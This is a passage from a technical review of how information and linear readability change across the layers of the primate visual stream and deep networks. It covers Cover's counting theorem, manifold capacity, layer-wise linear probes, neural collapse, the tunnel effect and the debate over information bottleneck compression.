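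Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, added measurements of human behaviour. They made 5,760 images by rendering 64 three-dimensional objects, eight in each of eight categories, against random natural backgrounds. Across 64 tests, 104 people saw each image for a tenth of a second and chose among eight answers. In some tests they had to identify a category, such as cars or boats, and in others a particular car or face. Each object kept a fixed view in roughly a third of the tests, and its position, size and pose varied in the rest.

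Majaj and colleagues scored each test with d′, which converts the rates of correct detections and false alarms into units of standard deviation and subtracts the second from the first. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to 84% correct on an unbiased yes-or-no question. People averaged 3.46 on categories, 1.49 on individual cars and 0.50 on individual faces.

The neural data came from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, in two monkeys that saw the same images. Majaj and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the firing rates and tested whether the classifiers scored lower on the tests that people found harder. The rank correlation between one person's scores and those of the whole group was about 0.93. Classifiers using 128 IT sites reached a correlation statistically indistinguishable from this. No classifier that used V4, simulated V1 neurons or raw pixels did.

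The V4 classifiers often did worse than people when an object's view varied, but better on some tests with a fixed view. Tangling would produce this pattern. When the view is fixed, little but the background varies, so each object's manifold is smaller and a linear classifier can use the fine detail in V4. That same detail interferes with classification when the view varies.

The comparison also shows how much linear accessibility depends on the number of neurons. By extrapolation, matching people's typical accuracy would take about 529 IT sites or about 22,000 V4 sites, although the V4 classifiers would still do poorly on different tests than people do. These figures are for responses averaged over at least 28 presentations of each image. Majaj and colleagues multiplied 529 by 2, because most sites picked up several neurons at once, and by about 60, because a person sees the image only once.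 That gives roughly 60,000 single neurons. They also assumed that monkeys and people find the same tests hard.

Properties other than identity also become accessible along the stream, some of them before IT. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports that most V4 sites respond more strongly both to natural texture and to higher contrast, so no single site's response distinguishes a low-contrast texture from high-contrast noise. A linear decoder can separate the two using the whole population, after the analysis removes the direction along which contrast changes the responses.

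A good linear readout does not prove that the brain reads IT this way, but other evidence does connect IT to recognition. DiCarlo and colleagues cite experiments in which artificially stimulating IT neurons biased what monkeys reported seeing. Damage to IT can impair the ability to distinguish complex objects, though some studies found no such deficit.

### Sampling and feedback

If V4 and IT are treated as H_k and H_{k+1}, the data processing inequality implies that V4 holds at least as much information about the object as IT does. The recordings cannot test this, because the inequality applies to complete representations. About 10 million neurons carry signals out of IT, and Majaj and colleagues sampled 168 sites. The recorded part of IT may easily hold more label information than the recorded part of V4.

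For example, all of Majaj and colleagues' electrodes were in the left hemisphere, and V4 neurons respond mainly to the opposite half of the visual field. When objects appeared on the left, accuracy fell by about 20% for V4 and 3% for IT. The missing information was presumably in the right V4. But poor coverage of the visual field can't be the whole explanation for V4's weak correlation with human scores. With objects only in the right half of the field, the correlation was still just 0.47. In a further set of 32 tests, with every object at the centre of gaze, it was −0.20, against 0.87 for IT.

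Hung and colleagues recorded their sites one after another and combined the responses as if the neurons varied independently. Correlated noise could make the information available in a single viewing higher or lower than these combined responses suggest. Majaj and colleagues recorded many sites at once and found that shuffling the trials, which removes such correlations, made no difference to how well IT predicted the human pattern.

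The inequality also requires IT to depend on the image only through V4, but feedback fibres run from higher areas to lower ones, and any fibre that bypasses V4 violates this condition. Even if V4 were IT's only source, IT could hold more information than V4 within a given time window. If an experimenter counts spikes in both areas from 70 to 170 milliseconds, some of the IT activity reflects V4 spikes from before that window, and circuits within IT can accumulate signals that V4 sent at different moments.

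Feedback may matter little for recognizing an object at a quick glance. Each stage adds only about 10 milliseconds, and Hung and colleagues could decode an object's group with 70% accuracy from a single 12.5-millisecond slice of IT activity, 125 milliseconds after the picture appeared. DiCarlo and Cox argue that this leaves no time for a signal to reach IT, return to V1 and come back up. Harder images may depend more on feedback. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found that for many of these images, a linear decoder could not identify the object from IT until about 150 to 200 milliseconds. Artificial networks without feedback explained about half of the image-driven variance in the earliest IT responses, but less than 20% at those later times.

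If the images come in random order and the monkey has no other clue to the current image, all the information IT holds about that image came through the eyes. The complete retinal response up to that moment therefore still holds at least as much information about the image as IT does.

### Counting what a flat boundary can separate

The geometry explains why a change of format can help a linear reader so much. Take N points and give each one of two labels, which allows 2^N labellings. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of them a flat boundary can realise:

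C(N,d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

Here d is the number of adjustable weights, including the bias if there is one. The points must be in general position, which for points in a plane means that no three lie on a line.

The formula follows from adding one point at a time. Every labelling that a boundary can realise for the first N points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when a suitable boundary can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so this happens for C(N,d−1) of the labellings. Therefore

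C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d−1).

In the plane with a bias, d is 3. A line can produce all 8 labellings of three points. For 6 of these, the fourth point can take either label, so a line can produce 8 + 6 = 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are XOR and its opposite. In three dimensions with a bias, d is 4, and the formula gives all 16.

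With twice as many points as weights, a flat boundary can produce exactly half of the possible labellings. When the number of weights is large, this fraction falls sharply around that ratio. With 100 weights, a flat boundary can produce nearly all labellings of 150 points, but only about 0.1% of the labellings of 250.

DiCarlo and colleagues estimate that V1 has about 30 times as many output neurons as the stage before it. One possible reason for this expansion is that a linear classifier can produce more labellings of the same points when they span more dimensions. The extra neurons add dimensions only if their responses are nonlinear, because weighted sums of the inputs would leave the points in a subspace with no more dimensions than before.

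With 256 sites and a bias, a linear probe can separate 77 average responses in general position into any possible grouping, so the classifier of Hung and colleagues could in principle have memorised which pictures belonged to which group. Two of their checks make this unlikely to be the main explanation for its accuracy. Accuracy was much lower when they assigned the pictures to groups at random, and only slightly lower when they tested the real groups on pictures left out of training.

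### From points to manifolds

An object produces a manifold of responses, and a boundary has to put the whole manifold on one side. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2018) extended the theory to manifolds. Its central quantity is manifold capacity, which *Neural population geometry* (2021) defines as the critical number of linearly separable category manifolds per neuron. For single points with random labels, Cover's count gives a capacity of 2.

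An extreme case shows what extent does to this number. Suppose that each of P manifolds is a flat sheet with D dimensions that stretches to infinity, and that the sheets lie in random directions in a space of N neurons. A boundary that does not cut a sheet must run parallel to it, which imposes D conditions on the weights. All the sheets together impose PD conditions and leave N − PD weights free. With those weights, the boundary only has to separate P points, so the limit is P = 2(N − PD), or

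P/N = 2/(1 + 2D).

With 1,000 neurons, a linear reader can separate about 2,000 points under random labels but only about 400 infinite two-dimensional sheets.

Real manifolds lie between these extremes, and Chung and colleagues use a radius and a dimension to describe where. Both come from anchor points, the points on each manifold that determine where the separating boundary must go. Roughly, the radius measures how far the anchor points lie from the manifold's centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin, and the dimension measures how many directions they spread in. A smaller radius or dimension means a higher capacity. Chung and colleagues worked this out for ellipsoids, for shapes with corners and for rings, such as the responses to an object that turns through a full circle.

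Unlike linear accessibility, capacity is an average over random ways of dividing the objects into two classes, so it can rise even if one particular label becomes harder to read. Capacity also does not measure information. Halving a manifold's radius raises the capacity, but an unlimited reader could undo the shrinking, and only a complete collapse would destroy the information about pose.

In 2020 Cohen, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky measured capacity across the layers of several deep networks trained to classify images. Capacity increased along the layers, while the manifolds' radius, their dimension and the correlations between them decreased.

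## Image classifiers probed layer by layer

Manifold capacity does not refer to any particular label. In 2016 Alain and Bengio had asked the narrower question of how well a linear probe at each layer of an image classifier can predict the classes the network was trained to recognize. They introduced the question with two versions of a photograph of a lion: the picture itself and a hex dump, which lists the file's bytes as hexadecimal digits. Both versions contain the same information about whether the photograph shows a lion, which is at most one bit. A person would quickly recognize the lion in the picture but not in the digits. A computer can convert the digits into the picture almost instantly, so the difference lies in what human eyes can use. Two layers of a network may likewise differ in what a linear probe can use.

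### Probe results in four networks

The first network was a small classifier for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. It has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by two fully connected layers. Alain and Bengio fitted probes before and after each convolution, ReLU and pooling step, which merges neighbouring positions. In the trained network, the test error fell from each probe to the next, with one small exception. The error also fell in the untrained network, whose weights were still random, from 8% to 2%.

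ResNet-50 is a much larger network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on its input had an error of 0.99, and a probe on the last of its 16 blocks had 0.31. The blocks form four stages, and the network shrinks the image and doubles the number of features between stages.

| Blocks | Features per probe | Error at the stage's first block | Error at its last block |
|---|---|---|---|
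| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The error rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77 between blocks 7 and 8. By Fano's inequality, an error of 0.31 on 1,000 equally frequent classes guarantees about 6 bits of information about the class, out of a possible 10. The network computes its last block from the pixels, so the pixels must contain at least that much information about the class. The input probe's error of 0.99 guarantees only 0.02 bits.

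The third network, Inception v3, also classifies ImageNet photographs. Each of its 17 probes received 1,000 randomly chosen features. At the start of training, every probe had an error of 100%. After two weeks of training, the error decreased smoothly with depth, again almost without exception.

For the fourth, Alain and Bengio deliberately chose a bad design, a stack of 128 fully connected layers that would normally fail to learn MNIST. They added a skip connection that carried the input past the first half of the stack. The network then trained successfully, and nothing in its loss indicated a problem. The probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first half, although its weights were not zero. The later layers received their information through the skip connection, so a probe can do better there than in the first half without contradicting the data processing inequality.

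### Why the earlier layers improve as well

The network's output is a linear classifier applied to the last hidden layer, so the cross-entropy loss is low only if the classes are close to linearly separable there. The loss does not directly reward separability in earlier layers, and Alain and Bengio call the gains in those layers a by-product. They found the regularity of these gains surprising and left explaining it to later work.

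The gradual improvement in linear probe accuracy across layers may be partly because one layer can do only a limited amount of reshaping, so the work has to be spread over several. In ResNet-50, each block also adds a correction to its input, which favours gradual change. Neither reason guarantees an improvement at every layer, since a network could in principle rearrange its activations so that a linear probe does worse for several layers and better only at the end.

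The untrained MNIST network shows that some of the gain requires no learning. Random filters followed by a nonlinear step spread the images over more dimensions, and by Cover's count a flat boundary can then separate them in more ways. The largest single improvement came at the first ReLU, as expected, because a linear step such as a convolution cannot raise linear accessibility. In the trained network, the error also fell across the convolutions. These gains must come from how the probes were fitted to limited data. For example, a probe that stops training early will find a useful direction sooner if the filters have already amplified it.

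Random features were enough to remove most of the errors in classifying ten digits, but the probes on Inception v3 could not classify images using 1,000 of its features until training had begun.

Labels are not necessary for accessibility to rise either. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) examined deep belief networks, which learn to model their input one layer at a time, without class labels. On MNIST, a measure of how well the classes separate still improved steadily over tens of layers. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* tested a label-free learning rule with three components, one of which relies on successive inputs tending to show the same object. The accuracy of a linear readout rose with depth until it levelled off. It did not rise when the experimenters disabled any one of the components, and it fell when they shuffled the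 order of the inputs. A classification loss is therefore one of several causes of rising accessibility, but depth alone is not sufficient.

### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a stricter regularity using a different measure. Instead of fitting probes, they compared the scatter of activations within each class with the distances between classes. Let h_ci be the activations for example i of class c, m_c the mean for that class, m the overall mean, and n_c the number of examples in the class, out of n in total. Then

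S_B = (1/n) Σ_c n_c (m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ

S_W = (1/n) Σ_c Σ_i (h_ci − m_c)(h_ci − m_c)ᵀ

D = Tr(S_W S_B⁺).

S_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S_B, which inverts it along the directions in which the class means differ and ignores all others. D is called the separation fuzziness, and it is small when each class forms a tight cluster far from the rest. The law is that, after l layers of a trained network,

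D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. Every layer thus reduces the fuzziness by the same factor. In nine fully connected networks that He and Su trained on pictures of clothing, the correlation between log D and the layer number lay between −0.997 and −1. In one of these networks, with 20 layers, ρ was 0.818. The fuzziness halved every three and a half layers, which brings it down to about 2% of its original value by the last hidden layer.

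The law appears only late in training. Early on, the first layers make faster progress than the later ones, which then catch up. In residual networks (ResNets), the law holds from block to block but not from layer to layer. It disappears without batch normalisation, which rescales the activations at each layer. It also does not seem to hold for the language model BERT.

He and Su suggest that equal progress would be desirable because it makes the total reduction robust to small disturbances to the weights. The total reduction is the product of the layers' reduction ratios. If a disturbance changes every ratio by the same small ε, the relative change in the product is ε times the sum of the reciprocals of the ratios. For a given total reduction, this sum is smallest when the ratios are all equal. This does not explain why training would arrive at equal ratios, and He and Su consider the mechanism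 an open question.

The law also does not imply that linear accessibility rises at a constant rate, because fuzziness can fall while linear accessibility stays the same. Suppose a layer has two activations, s + n and n, where s is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and n is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The class means differ only in the first activation, which has variance 1 within each class, so D is 1. If the next layer subtracts the second activation from the first and keeps the second, its activations are s and n, and D falls to 0. This layer is injective, so no information is lost, and a linear probe on the earlier layer could already do the subtraction.

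Something similar happens in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that under certain conditions a closely related measure, within-class variance relative to between-class variance, falls by at least a constant factor per layer. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives how the decrease depends on the ratio of depth to width. The measure falls even though no layer in such a network can make a class easier for the best linear probe to predict.

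He and Su report that fuzziness may increase with depth in untrained networks, although the probe error fell in the untrained MNIST network.

### Neural collapse

At the last layer, the classes tighten towards a simple geometric limit. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They trained 480 models in all, across three types of network and seven data sets. The activations for each class shrank towards the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(C−1), which for ten classes gives about 96 degrees. The weights of the network's final classifier aligned with these means, so the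 classifier in effect chose the class with the nearest mean.

Training images in this arrangement are linearly separable with a wide margin. With ten equally frequent classes, complete collapse would reduce each class to a single point, and the layer would contain only 3.3 bits about the training image, all of them about its class. In practice the clusters keep some width, and an unlimited decoder could amplify the remaining differences within them.

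Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers too, usually more in deeper ones. Nearly all the reduction in within-class variance occurred in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept growing with depth. This fits poorly with the idea that every layer makes equal progress, but fuzziness combines the two quantities, so it can still fall when only one improves.

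These measurements come mainly from training images, but researchers usually score probes on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the collapse does not extend to test images in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In several settings, networks with more collapse on the training set did worse on test images or on other tasks. Papyan and colleagues had found that test accuracy improved while collapse progressed, so the relation between collapse and test accuracy depends on the setting.

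### The tunnel effect

When a network has more layers than its task requires, linear probes can come close to its final accuracy well before the last layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, fitted linear probes throughout networks trained on small photographs and looked for the first layer at which the probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this was layer 7 in VGG-19, a plain convolutional network with 19 layers, and layer 20 in ResNet-34. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

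Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened only the tunnel, which always began at about the fourth layer. The tunnel was shorter when there were more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the extractor took up 29 of ResNet-34's 34 layers. Shorter versions of VGG-19 reached similar accuracy as long as they were at least as deep as the extractor.

Inside the tunnel, the activations became concentrated in fewer dimensions. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions with at least a thousandth of the variance of the strongest one, and in VGG-19 the count fell to roughly the number of classes. This compression had little effect on accuracy on the network's own task but lowered accuracy on other tasks. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell.

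So the same layers can keep one label easy to read while making another harder. A loss of information about the second label is also possible under the data processing inequality, but the probes cannot show whether it happened. Directions with very little variance may still contain the distinctions that the new task needs, in a form that a probe fitted to limited data fails to use.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general the tunnel effect is with 64 networks and 8,604 probes. They measured the tunnel by dividing accuracy on other tasks at the second-to-last layer by the accuracy at the best layer. Of the 64 networks, 39 kept less than 80% of their best accuracy, which they count as a strong tunnel, and 4 kept at least 95%. The number of training classes had the greatest influence on this share.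 Training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images raised it from 64% to 78% on average, and larger images also raised it. Of eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet, only the two versions of ResNet-50 had a tunnel, and it was weak.

The two groups disagree about whether the later layers, or tunnel, matter. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five classes and then on five others, and found that accuracy hardly changed when they swapped the tunnels from the two stages. Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, and the swap lowered accuracy on the first task from 64% to 38%. The tunnel still matters in VGG-19, since performance deteriorated badly when Masarczyk and colleagues reset its weights to their values before training.

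*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in ResNet-152, probe accuracy at telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124 of 152. A clustering method that uses no labels still found changes in the later layers, which a probe cannot register once its accuracy has reached its maximum.

### How much of the rise comes from the measurement?

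The probes on the large networks used averaged or sampled features, not full states, and in ResNet-50 the number of features grew with depth. Accuracy could therefore rise even if the accessibility of the full representation did not change.

A rough check using the error at each stage of ResNet-50 suggests that the growing number of features explains little of the trend. The error falls by 0.68 from the input to the last block, and 0.53 of that fall occurs between blocks of the same stage, where the probes had equal numbers of features. The first two doublings of the number of features changed the error by 0.01 each, in opposite directions, and the third lowered it by 0.10.

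Averaging is harder to rule out, because averaged features, unlike full states, can gain label information from one block to the next. The problem is worst at the input, where averaging leaves only three numbers, the mean amounts of red, green and blue. An error of 0.99 there shows how poorly an image's average colour predicts its class, and is not a fair measure of what a linear classifier could do with all the pixels.

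Each probe of Inception v3 used 1,000 of its layer's features, which was a quarter of the features in the smallest layers but about 0.2% of the 426,320 in the largest. Alain and Bengio call this an unfair advantage for the small layers, but add that 11 of the 17 layers had more than 200,000 features and so are reasonably comparable with one another.

The choice of features can even reverse a comparison. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) probed a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches and learns without labels. On MNIST, probe accuracy peaked at 87.3% in the second block and fell to 77.2% at the output. A similar peak in the middle layers is common in language models. A linear classifier on the raw pixels scored 91.6%, higher than the probes at any layer, but it used the whole image, whereas the probes used only the last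 patch's vector from each layer.

The small MNIST network gives the clearest evidence of a real gain in linear accessibility, because Alain and Bengio fitted their probes there without sampling or averaging. Its layers differ in size, but they contain no information that the pixels lack, so the fall in error from 8% to 2% with random weights is a gain in what linear probes can use. For ImageNet, the direction of the trend is well supported, but its exact size depends on the features that the probes received.

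### Logic gate networks in which accuracy falls

The information in a network can also become harder to read out with depth. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies networks built from Boolean gates such as AND and XOR. Each gate takes two bits from the previous layer, and training selects which of the 16 possible functions of two bits it computes. The wiring between layers is usually random and fixed.

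The accuracy of linear probes on these randomly wired networks improved little after the first few layers, then declined gradually on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks' own accuracy followed the same pattern. With 12,000 gates per layer, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.6% with 4 layers to 47.9% with 150.

An and colleagues attribute the decline to the way random wiring spreads the training signal. An early gate soon becomes connected to almost every output, and the corrections from different outputs fade or cancel each other out. This happened even with techniques that kept all the layers learning.

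Lost information may also contribute. Most gates in these networks copy one of their two inputs and discard the other. Suppose every bit feeds two gates and each gate copies one of its inputs at random. A bit disappears when neither of its gates copies it, so a quarter of the bits are gone after one such layer. Later layers cannot recover them unless other bits duplicate them. An and colleagues did not measure label information, so their probes do not show how much of the decline is due to lost information and how much to reduced accessibility.

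In the proposed alternative, each gate reads one bit from the corresponding gate in the previous layer and one bit directly from the input image. With this design, probe accuracy rose steadily with depth, and the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.6% with 4 layers to 56.5% with 150. The layers do not form a chain, because each one can take in information that the previous layer lacked. The networks encode a CIFAR image as 46,080 bits, and a first layer of 12,000 gates can read at most 24,000 of them, which leaves at least 22,000 bits that only later layers can read. The rise in probe accuracy may therefore partly reflect an increase in label information from one layer to the next, though no layer can contain more label information than the image does.

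### How much each layer discards

The class-probe experiments do not measure how much of the image's other detail the layers lose. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, which tested nine ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50. At each convolution, they fitted a linear decoder that takes the filters' output at one position and reconstructs the small patch of activations the filters read there. The score, R², is the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovers on new images.

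In seven of the nine networks, R² for filters that cover more than one position fell from close to 1 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. The number of directions in which the patches vary, relative to the number of output features, predicted R² better than depth did. In ResNet-50, the input to layers that expand the number of features was almost fully recoverable at every depth.

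As class probes improve through ResNet-50, many of its convolutions pass on less and less of what they receive. The decoder scores do not measure how much information about the input remains, however. They are lower bounds, because more complex decoders recovered more. Neighbouring outputs may also contain what a single output lacks, because filters at adjacent positions cover overlapping patches. ResNet-50's skip connections also carry activations around the convolutions.

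Mutual information is hard to estimate directly in networks of this size. Spiridonov and colleagues cite a study of the network VGG16 by Wickstrøm and others, in which the estimates satisfied the data processing inequality at every layer except one. The inequality is a theorem, so if the estimates were for full layers in a simple chain, the exception must be an estimation error.

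## Small networks in which information loss was measured directly

Researchers can most easily study whether layers discard information in a network small enough to run every possible input through. The best-known experiment of this kind tested the information bottleneck theory, according to which a network performs well on new data because its layers discard most of the information they receive about the input.

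### The information bottleneck

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that a good layer keeps as much label information as it can and as little other information about the input as it can. In the notation used here, the goal is to minimise

I(X;H_k) − β I(Y;H_k),

where β sets how much input information a bit of label information is worth.

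Tishby and Zaslavsky gave a statistical reason for discarding input information. If a representation takes K different values, the label information estimated from n training examples can exceed the true value by an amount of order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of labels. K is roughly 2 to the power of the input information, so removing one bit of input information halves this bound. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on new inputs. But the argument relies on a worst-case bound, and a network with a large bound may still have a small error.

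Tishby and Zaslavsky also connected their theory to linear separability. A single sigmoid neuron can compute the exact probability of a label if its inputs are independent of each other once the label is known. The two XOR bits are far from meeting this condition, since the label and one bit determine the other. They suggest that hidden layers are needed to bring the features closer to independence. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the XOR hidden layer (h1, h2), the inputs with label 0 give (0,0) and (2,1), so the two activations still depend on each other, yet a line separates the classes.

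In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the theory on a network that sorted 12-bit strings into two classes. It had five hidden layers, with 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. The neurons used tanh, a function whose output ranges from −1 to 1 and levels off, or saturates, at both ends. To estimate information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins, replaced each activation with its bin number, and counted how often each combination of bins occurred over all 4,096 inputs.

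They plotted the estimates on what they called the information plane, with input information on one axis and label information on the other. Each layer traces a path across this plane during training. Both estimates rose during an initial fitting phase, then the estimate of input information fell during a much longer compression phase. They attributed the fall to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. Once the error is small, these updates become mostly random, and they argued that this randomness removes information about the input that the task does not need.

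### Why the input information could not have fallen

The 4,096 inputs were equally likely, so the input had 12 bits of entropy. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) points out that for almost any choice of weights, every hidden layer of such a network contains all 12 bits throughout training.

Two inputs x and x′ give a neuron the same weighted sum only if w·(x − x′) = 0. In the space of possible weights, the solutions to this equation form a flat slice with zero volume. The 4,096 inputs make about 8 million pairs, but even together their slices have zero volume, so weights drawn at random will almost certainly lie on none of them. Tanh is strictly increasing, so different sums give different outputs. The output of even one neuron can therefore identify the input, and a layer of three neurons need not lose any information that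 a layer of ten contained. If the inputs vary continuously, the input information is infinite instead, and in either case it cannot shrink during training.

Because computers store a limited number of digits, some different inputs can produce exactly the same stored activation. In double precision, for example, tanh of any number above about 19 is stored as exactly 1. But sorting activations into 30 bins merges them at much smaller inputs.

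A single tanh neuron that Goldfeld and colleagues use as an illustration makes the effect easy to calculate. It has four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and it learns to separate 3 from the others. As training increases the weight w, the bias stays near −2.3w, so the activation is tanh(w(x − 2.3)). With 30 bins, the figures are:

| Weight w | Activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | True input information (bits) | Binned estimate (bits) |
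|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.053, −0.033, −0.013, 0.007 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | −0.786, −0.578, −0.254, 0.139 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.99995, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.999999999, −0.999996, −0.989, 0.885 | 2 | 0.81 |

The four activations differ in every row, so inverting the tanh recovers the input exactly. The estimate rises while the activations spread out over the bins, then falls as three of them move into the lowest bin. The neuron therefore appears to go through a compression phase even though it loses no information. The binned label information is 0.81 bits in every row, the full entropy of this label.

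The crowding does help a logistic probe whose weights are capped in size. The gap between the closest activations of the two classes grows from 0.02 in the first row to 1.87 in the last. A probe with arbitrarily large weights could read the label in any row, but a capped probe does much better in the last. The apparent loss of input information therefore accompanies a gain in linear accessibility for the capped probe.

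Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the binned estimate measures clustering. The estimate is high when the activations occupy many bins and low when they gather in a few. When the researchers repeated the calculation for the 2017 network with smaller bins, the curves approached a constant 12 bits.

### Experiments with other activation functions

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, which does not level off for positive inputs. The estimated information about the input then rose steadily in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU on MNIST, using an estimator that assumes a little noise in the activations instead of sorting them into bins.

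They used a model with one hidden neuron and a normally distributed input to trace the difference to saturation. As the weight grows, nearly all of a tanh neuron's activations end up in the two outermost bins, which leaves the estimate at about 1 bit. A ReLU neuron sends half the inputs to zero and spreads the other half over more and more bins. ReLU can destroy information, because it gives all negative sums the same output, while tanh loses practically none. The estimates nevertheless showed compression only in the tanh networks.

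Saxe and colleagues also tested whether compression explains generalisation. They could calculate the information exactly in linear networks with normally distributed inputs by assuming a fixed amount of noise. These networks did not compress, whether they generalised well or overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted. Compression also appeared when every update was computed from the whole training set, so random updates were not necessary for it.

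One of their experiments supports a weaker version of the theory. They trained a linear network on 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, but total information about the inputs did not follow this pattern. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase.

In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) replied that Saxe and colleagues had used unsuitable bins for ReLU. The largest activations can differ a hundredfold between layers and between stages of training, so if the bins span one fixed range, all of a layer's activations may fall into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead set the bin borders separately for each layer at each stage, so that every bin contained the same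 number of distinct activation values.

Some ReLU networks now showed compression, others only fitting, and others neither, though they differed only in their random initial weights. The average over 50 of them was nearly flat. Several other activation functions that do not saturate at both ends showed compression on average, and penalizing large weights produced it in ReLU networks too. The estimate can therefore fall without saturation. Accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers.

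Geiger (2020) considers the adaptive results particularly hard to interpret, because the bins are narrowest where activations crowd together (*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*). The bins also change during training, so a change in the estimate may come from moving bin borders as well as from the activations. Adaptive bins make layers easier to compare, but they don't remove the basic problem that the estimate depends on bins that aren't part of the network.

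### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made input information meaningful by adding random noise to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use:

H_k = f_k(H_{k−1}) + Z_k,

where Z_k is normally distributed with standard deviation β and independent of everything before it. Nobody can then reliably distinguish two activations that lie much closer together than β. Input information is finite and can fall, and the data processing inequality holds for it.

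With β = 0.01, the neuron in the table does lose information. At w = 0.2, neighbouring activations are at least 20 standard deviations apart, so nearly all of the 2 bits survive. At w = 2, the activations for −3 and −1 differ by only 0.000004, so no decoder can tell them apart. The activation for 1 is about one standard deviation away, so a decoder can distinguish it from them only some of the time.

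Saxe and colleagues objected that noise assumed only for the analysis plays no part in the network's operation, and that two linear networks computing the same function can then have different information values. Training with noise avoids the first objection, and a small amount changes the network very little. A convolutional network made about 50 errors on MNIST without noise, 51 at noise level β = 0.1, and 2,200 at β = 0.5.

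Real compression can occur in networks with noise. In a noisy version of the 2017 network, the last hidden layer's information about the input rose for the first 28 epochs (passes through the training data) and began to fall around epoch 80, when the activations started to cluster. Goldfeld and colleagues then retrained the network with a constraint that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped most neurons from saturating. The tight clusters and the compression both disappeared. This network generalised slightly better without compression. Its accuracy on new inputs was 98%, against 97% before, and the late rise in test loss disappeared.

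The method is practical only for very small layers because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even for this network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that the estimates remained stable.

Binning fails differently for large layers. With only two bins per neuron, nearly every one of 10,000 MNIST images had its own combination of bins at every layer of the convolutional network, so the estimate stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits throughout training. Yet the activations for images of the same digit were moving closer together in the later layers.

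### Estimates that grow with depth

Binned estimates can also rise from one layer to the next, which true mutual information cannot do in a simple chain. Geiger explains that the layers form a Markov chain but their binned versions need not. The network computes the next layer from the exact activations, including detail lost in binning. For example, if a layer has the activations in the first row of the table and the next layer computes tanh(20h), the result is almost exactly the second row. The binned estimate rises from 0.81 to 2 bits, while the true input information is 2 bits in both layers.

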